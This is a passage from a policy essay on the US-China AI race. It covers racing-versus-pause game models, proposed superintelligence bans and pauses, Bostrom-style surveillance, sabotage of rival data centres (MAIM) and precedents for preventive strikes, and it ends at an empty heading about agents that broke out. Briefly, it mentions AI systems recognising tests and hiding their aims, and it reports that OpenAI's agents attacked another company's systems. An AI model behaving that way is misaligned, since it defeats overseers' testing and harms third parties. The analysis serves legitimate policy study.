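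Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies that suit their own businesses. Anthropic, an AI company, wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

This history is good evidence about who gained from the story, but much weaker evidence about whether the story is true. British shipbuilders also profited from alarm about a German fleet, and the fleet was real. Critics of the race have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks that, by Transformer's account, shaped American policy on China.

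In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report contained no evidence for this, and Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. The commissioners also described OpenAI as "a closed model", and defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the smartest of them. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but people who ask for a wartime programme should show evidence that it is.

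### What is China doing?

The Chinese government's published plans are mainly about the economy. In its 2017 plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, promotes AI use throughout industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan of March 2026, planners wrote that the country would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits them to very little.

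Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, report that most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced AGI is imminent. They found no sign of a large state project to build it. They also describe China's steps on safety, including a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

Governments can conceal their aims, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But a secret attempt at superintelligence by the methods American companies use would require a huge number of scarce chips working together, which would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise its computing power.

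China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing their budgets with American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That argument is weaker for Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to reach superintelligence, with investment of more than $53 billion (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). American companies are still spending far more, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but Alibaba's plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Americans talk about superintelligence.

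Chip controls make this evidence harder to interpret. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. So China may be holding back because it lacks the means, which supporters of the controls can call a success. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Chinese companies use them to attempt much larger models, that would suggest a chip shortage had been holding them back. If the companies use them to run AI in factories and phone apps, the official strategy probably reflects China's real intentions.

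Chinese models are also close enough to American ones for a Chinese company to matter in the race even without a state plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The gap looks wider on a more recent measure. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model, ahead of two other leading Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The two comparisons use different tests, so they don't show that China has fallen further behind.

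Helberg's claim that China was racing to AGI therefore had little public evidence behind it in 2024. A weaker claim, that Chinese companies are competing hard and could one day take the lead, is true and gives the United States a reason to pay attention. It doesn't show that the Chinese government is rushing to build AGI, or that the United States can get there first only by rushing too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write three of the critics' main works, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him, so these works are less independent than they look. But Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, reached a similar view against his own inclination. He met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a reply to Lovely that Obsolete reprinted, Hsu found that they had no interest in an AI arms race and a "quiet confidence"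 that they could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

### Is the forecast making itself true?

The race story is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if it was false at first and people's belief in it changed what China does. It was probably false at first, at least in its claim about the Chinese state, but it is much harder to establish that people's belief in it changed China's actions.

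Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race could set off a security dilemma, in which each round of investment seems to prove that the race is real. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) similarly argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The most direct evidence is an anecdote. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

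The order of events fits the accusation. The chip controls came in 2022, the call for a Manhattan Project in 2024 and the Action Plan in July 2025, and the first signs of Chinese interest in superintelligence mostly came later. But Chinese companies had another reason to change their minds, since ChatGPT had shown that large AI models could make a great deal of money. Alibaba might have announced the same plan even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. So *a* is probably above zero, but nobody has measured it.

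Some advocates of racing could accept all this and still want to race, because a country that races alone will probably win, even if it eventually prompts the other side to start. Gwern grants that this is plausible and asks what the winner would do next. Suppose the United States has AGI a year before China, and the Chinese government realises its mistake and declares a national emergency. The Americans could attack Chinese computers, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern thinks it is hard to see why winning matters so much if they are unwilling to do anything that would make the lead permanent.

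### How long would a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson think any lead would be short. They argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the first moon landing, and that a leader's progress tends to help its competitors advance. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that a new method worked, other companies knew what to work on. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and practical skill, which are harder to copy than software.

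The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its systems then make research ten times faster. When its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader is ahead by five years' worth of ordinary progress. Arbel and Tokson reply that progress usually gets harder, and that chips and electricity would limit it. If so, the rival would close most of the gap soon after its own research sped up. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has, so a contest over electricity might not favour the United States.

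Even an enormous lead might not let one country impose its will on another. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse destroying all its weapons at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government might attack merely because it believed its rival was about to gain this ability.

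In *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz summarises, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman build on that danger to argue that the assumptions behind the race make it self-defeating. People want to race because they think superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if the Chinese government understands this, it will see the American programme as a threat to its existence and may attack before the programme succeeds. Racing would also increase the risk of losing control of the technology, and victory could concentrate power among a few Americans.

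Rendall and colleagues agree about loss of control but are less sure about war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless data centres. They think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Together, the critics present advocates of racing with a dilemma. If the winner's advantage would be decisive, the race could start a war, and if it would be small and brief, the race isn't worth much danger. The advocates' best reply is that the advantage would be moderate, big enough to be worth having but too small to frighten a rival into war. That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's claim that the survival of the free world is at stake, and it would justify much less risk.

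### What the game models assume

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the benefit of being first is larger than the perceived risk of hurrying, countries tend to hurry, even if both would prefer that neither did. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still hurry, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, and that both have the same information and see the risks in the same way, though American and Chinese officials may see them very differently.

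Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing served a country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause for safety. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence and both countries suffer. If the winner paused, the technology is safe, but pausing makes a country less likely to win. They value a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

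Suppose the two countries are evenly matched and a safe defeat is worth nothing. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, and speed matters a lot, its chance rises to 82%. Under these assumptions, the formulas show that whatever the other does, each country does better by racing if C is below 1.6 and by pausing if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each prefers to match the other's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt.

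The thresholds move a great deal if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| The case above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A safe defeat is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 15% | 38 | 171 |

Disagreement about the danger of hurrying therefore matters more than anything else in the table. Someone who puts the risk at 15% would want a mutual pause if they thought a catastrophe would be about twice as bad as victory would be good. Someone who puts it at 1% would have to think a catastrophe nearly forty times as bad. Many people would say human extinction is easily that bad, but even then the two sides might be in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

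The model also gives some support to Aschenbrenner. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time when both make the same choice. It does better by pausing even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The rival does better by racing unless C is above 3.9, since racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then just under 3%, compared with 15% if both race. So a big lead can make the world safer if the leader spends it on safety, although the follower remains dangerous.

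Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats a long competition as a single decision and ends the race as soon as someone wins. They think pauses are becoming more attractive because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. But most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and it includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Another, Leonard Dung, is also one of Rendall's co-authors. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued earlier that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

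### If someone else would build it anyway

AI companies make a similar argument, with a careless competitor in place of China. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that December. A few years later, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

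This lesser-evil argument depends heavily on the word "regardless". Hansson's test of alternative causes applies because the argument works only if powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without the careful company. One company may make little difference, but OpenAI set out to be a safer alternative to Google, and its success pushed Google to move faster. Each new competitor also gives the others another reason to hurry. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

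The companies can reply that a careful developer influences the others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google published similar policies within a year. A company with no leading models would probably have had less influence.

That policy also shows how competition can weaken a promise. It included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with its calculated bet, because a company that stops alone leaves frontier development to others. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when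 the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman also wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One of his reasons was "compute overhang", computing power that builds up while nobody uses it to train larger models. If the available computing power doubled every year and all companies stopped training larger models for three years, the first company to resume could use eight times as much at once. People would face one sudden jump instead of three smaller steps, and would have less chance to learn along the way.

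The overhang argument assumes that chips would keep accumulating during a pause. AI companies pay for many of those chips, so manufacturers would probably make fewer if the companies stopped training larger models. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to increase chip production. This seems inconsistent with fearing an overhang, since extra chips would make any later jump larger. The safety research done during a three-year pause would also have some value. The case for learning from early systems was strong when those systems had limited abilities, but it weakens as the next step comes closer to AGI.

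### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever others did. Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Two years earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

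Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that a company will slow down, because a company that intends to keep racing also gains if its rivals stop. The promise about evaluators is more informative, because people working inside a company could confirm to its competitors that it was keeping an agreement, which is what players in a stag hunt need to know. A company can also pause during a close race. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked another company's systems.

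Trump rejected the calls, saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would continue to (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

That month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States nevertheless announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names are weak evidence that the two governments are thinking about different things.

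Neither government has agreed to any limits, but a working channel between them could still help if the race is a stag hunt, because they could use it to correct false reports. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, talking will achieve little without inspections, and AI is hard to inspect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

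Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with safety research, which either country could share without waiting for the other. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about preventing that. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, and a government that thinks it is in a race may not want to share it.

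*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy that does not depend on who is right about China. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Resilience is useful whether or not China is racing. The countermeasures need more care, because Chinese planners may not be able to tell them from preparations for an attack.

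## Can a danger from superintelligence justify sabotage, surveillance or a ban before it exists?

Many critics of the race to superintelligence want governments to ban or slow its development. They too are asking for action against an anticipated problem, because nobody has built a superintelligence, let alone lost control of one. Some of their remedies would also be dangerous, so they have to meet the standard they set for the people who want to race.

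### A ban until it is safe

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 signatories.

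The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this doesn't follow from the poll, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

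The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was just a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. For now the demand would have nearly the same effect as a ban, because no company can show that a superintelligence would be safe. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, and much of the danger of a ban comes from enforcing it.

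In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well rather than writing its goals, so its aims may match theirs only during training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was food, but people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. They conclude that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have no reason to leave people the land and energy they need, and that nobody would get a second attempt at building one safely.

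Many AI researchers accept that training shapes a system's goals unreliably, but far fewer think disaster is nearly certain. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often about 5%. In a large survey, though, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on that scale. Unlike evolution, developers can also test and retrain a system many times. This helps less if the system can recognise a test and hide its aims.

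Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would make it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring. If a country built a large data centre outside the treaty and ignored every warning, the members would have to be willing to destroy the data centre, by bombing if necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a similar scheme, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

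Suppose such a ban would halve the chance of a catastrophe but also do harm, such as delaying new medicines and risking war over enforcement. If that expected harm is a fiftieth as large as the harm from the catastrophe, the ban is worth having when the chance of catastrophe is above 4%. If it is a tenth as large, the threshold rises to 20%. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% should support the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second, while Yudkowsky and Soares would support it in both.

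This assumes that the ban doesn't make a catastrophe more likely in some other way. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a good objection to a unilateral ban, but a much weaker one to a treaty that China has joined.

### A pause with an end date

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. It accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

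The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, mostly through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use. They would then move the chips to licensed sites and let each other's inspectors in. The planners think tracing would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level.

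Companies would keep improving AI under a limit that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The pause should not be permanent, because arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation.

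If the deal collapsed, the danger could be greater than before, because of the build-up of chips that worried Altman. The chance of catastrophe from a pause therefore depends partly on how the pause ends. The planners propose making the progress reversible. Each country could put its new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone, so that a broken agreement would return both to roughly where they began. But the planners also want companies to publish their research. Nobody could take that research back, and it would also help a secret project.

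Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15% in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and he calls the plan Russian roulette. He supports it as the lesser evil because he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. His argument depends on that estimate of the current risk. Someone who puts the current risk at 3% need not accept the plan, although that person would probably also put the plan's risk well below 15%. The group thinks there is only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt anything like the plan.

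The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that AI is useful for almost everything, unlike weapons, which negotiators can count and cap. It also argues that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else while it catches up. Alexander argues that because China is behind, it would accept the deal, since a tie is better than losing. Both may be right, in which case the hardest part of the negotiation could be persuading the United States.

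*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the plan describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but not how the two would make decisions together. They would have to agree, for example, on whether a new system was safe enough to justify raising the limit. By about 2040 in the scenario, the two countries trust their AI systems enough to give them the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, to prevent a leader from launching a strike for no reason. If they were wrong to trust the systems, they might be unable to take that power back.

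### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast behind both the ban and the pause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventors may make rapid progress, but companies and public institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to keep control of AI by fairly familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

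They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Better defences against hacking would help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Restricting AI to a few trusted developers would do harm if AI turned out to be normal, because it would concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Governments might limit access to the best systems to keep them away from dangerous people, but this would make it easier for those with access to dominate everyone else.

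This is a strong case for resilience but a weaker one against a ban. People can recover from an accident only if they survive it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure would kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on failures starting small and growing slowly enough for institutions to learn from them. Kokotajlo points out that AI companies are automating their own work before anyone else's. Any resulting speedup in AI research would not depend on hospitals and banks adopting the technology.

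Plan A includes more safeguards against concentrated power than a simple ban does. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, and the public to know what values developers put into their systems. But the plan also requires tracking nearly every advanced chip in the world, which only a very powerful authority could do. Dividing that authority between two governments, as the plan does, is safer than giving it to one, but it would not reassure people who distrust both.

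### Watching everyone

A treaty about data centres would not stop a danger that anyone could create at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his hypothetical examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

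Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, which is the world as it is now, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no world authority can make states cooperate. People's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

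These definitions explain why Bostrom considers such extreme policing. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that uploads everything to computers, which alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. If the danger came from states instead, for example because a weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first, the world would need much stronger global governance.

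Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend introducing the tags. He acknowledges that a repressive government could use such surveillance to make itself permanent, and that a world government could itself become a catastrophe. He also considers building the system now and switching it on only if a black ball appears. This is the arm-the-future argument that Gardiner criticised in the case of geoengineering. Bostrom himself warns that preparing for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use the system.

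Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres have nevertheless accused him of opening the way to tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan had already explained the danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have usually had richer and freer foreign rivals, so their subjects could compare their lives with those abroad and their leaders had a reason to reform. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals. Caplan guessed that such a government had a 5% chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

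The accusation is unfair to a paper that discusses the same danger at length, but Bostrom cannot control how others use his argument. His conclusion is conditional, and a government that wanted the tags for other reasons could easily drop the condition. The ordinary harm of mass surveillance would start immediately, long before anyone knew whether the urn contained a black ball.

Supervising AI could be less intrusive at first, because training the most advanced systems requires enormous data centres, and inspectors can monitor those instead of people. Alexander expects this to change as chips and methods improve. Once researchers could train a dangerous system on a university's equipment, a deal between distrustful governments would no longer work, and he thinks that preventing this progress entirely might require measures that look authoritarian. A long ban on superintelligence could therefore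 start with inspections of a few hundred buildings and eventually require surveillance closer to Bostrom's tags.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose sabotage instead. They think a moratorium would lack enforcement, and that great powers will refuse to let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI. If one state tries, they expect others to disable its project, first by covertly interfering with training and, if that fails, by physically attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope each state will foresee the sabotage and not make the attempt.

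Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, soon objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that nobody could tell when the moment to attack had come. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war.

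Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could prevent retaliation by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. He would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own harder to destroy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone can recognise a missile attack, see it coming and tell who launched it, and the victim can be confident of hitting back. AI development has no comparable signal, and an attack on it may be hard to trace and may not work. A defender of mutual sabotage replied beneath the article that thousands of AI systems doing all of a developer's research would be a clear enough signal, and that the process would take months. David Abecassis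 of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting for that stage could be too late, so governments would need to set the threshold for acting earlier.

An earlier line would produce more false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but also report a bid in 10% of the years without one. After a report, the chance that the bid was real would be about 16%. If every report led to an attack, about five out of six attacks would hit a country that had made no bid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The threat of attack would make it harder still, because it would give both countries a reason to hide their work.

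Secret sabotage is also dangerous if it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its computers. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage is a proportionate defence that keeps some balance of power. Their argument is strongest when the bid is real and obvious, and most of the objections concern cases where it is neither.

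### What bombing reactors achieved

Governments have attacked a rival's unfinished weapons project before. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons but had no fully organised programme to build them. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and inspectors were monitoring it.

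After the attack, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from detention and started a secret weapons programme. It used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, needed no foreign reactor, and grew to employ thousands of people. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. On this account, Israel's attack delayed Iraq's path to a plutonium bomb but gave Saddam a much stronger reason to pursue a uranium one.

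Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and might have had one by then if the reactor had survived. They are also right to take Saddam's intentions seriously. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki found from captured Iraqi records that he had hoped nuclear weapons would allow him to fight a conventional war against Israel. Not every strike causes a backlash, either. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

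Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about what Iraq did after Israel's 1981 attack is better than anyone's evidence about what it would have done without the attack. The war over Kuwait led to the destruction of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Without that war, Israel might have faced a bomb in the 1990s that its own attack had encouraged Iraq to build.

In Iraq in 2003 the forecast itself was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded mainly to remove chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that they said were growing. The journalist Ron Suskind, in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), reports that Vice-President Dick Cheney had wanted to treat a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. This is the step from "might" to "must" that Nordmann criticised.

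American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions were lifted. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq for less than four months when the war began, and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A few more months of inspections would have done little harm and might have shown that the danger did not exist.

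The evidence about Iran was much better. Before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. But American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building a weapon. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed three sites.

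American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors in July, and in the following months the inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium was. The strikes destroyed valuable equipment but left other governments knowing less about what remained. They did not settle the dispute, and the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026. The second war makes it much harder to tell whether the first strikes made Iran's leaders more determined to build a bomb.

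A data centre is easier to replace than a reactor if its owner can get the chips, and a copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives. An attack might therefore gain less time than Israel gained by bombing the Osirak reactor. But very few factories make advanced chips, so an attack could cause a longer delay if the target country had lost its supply.

### May a state strike first?

The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent only if the enemy clearly intends harm, its preparations have made that intention a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on the Israeli border. He rejects wars fought merely to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

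David Luban goes a little further in *Preventive War* (2004). He would allow preventive force against a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, violent ideology, record of aggression and growing ability to carry out its threats. Only the state's likely victims would have this right. Like the United Nations panel, he fears that a broader rule would permit too many wars.

Most AI projects would fail both tests. An American or Chinese company that trains a powerful model may want money or prestige, and it would use the same chips if its government wanted to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a declared attempt at permanent dominance would meet Walzer's first condition, and it might if a government announced such an attempt and meant it.

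Loss of control is a harder case, because the developer would not intend any harm. Walzer and Luban wrote about enemies, and a dangerous AI project is in some ways more like a neighbour's reactor that is about to melt down. If a state knew that the reactor would kill millions of its people, and the neighbour refused every offer of help, many would think the state was justified in using force. But nobody understands superintelligence as well as engineers understand reactor meltdowns, so a government that bombed another country to prevent superintelligence would be acting on a contested theory.

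Yudkowsky and Soares face the same problem when they propose destroying data centres outside their treaty. A treaty would help by defining the violation in advance and requiring many governments to agree that it had occurred, but it would not make attacking a nuclear power any safer.

### The agents that broke out

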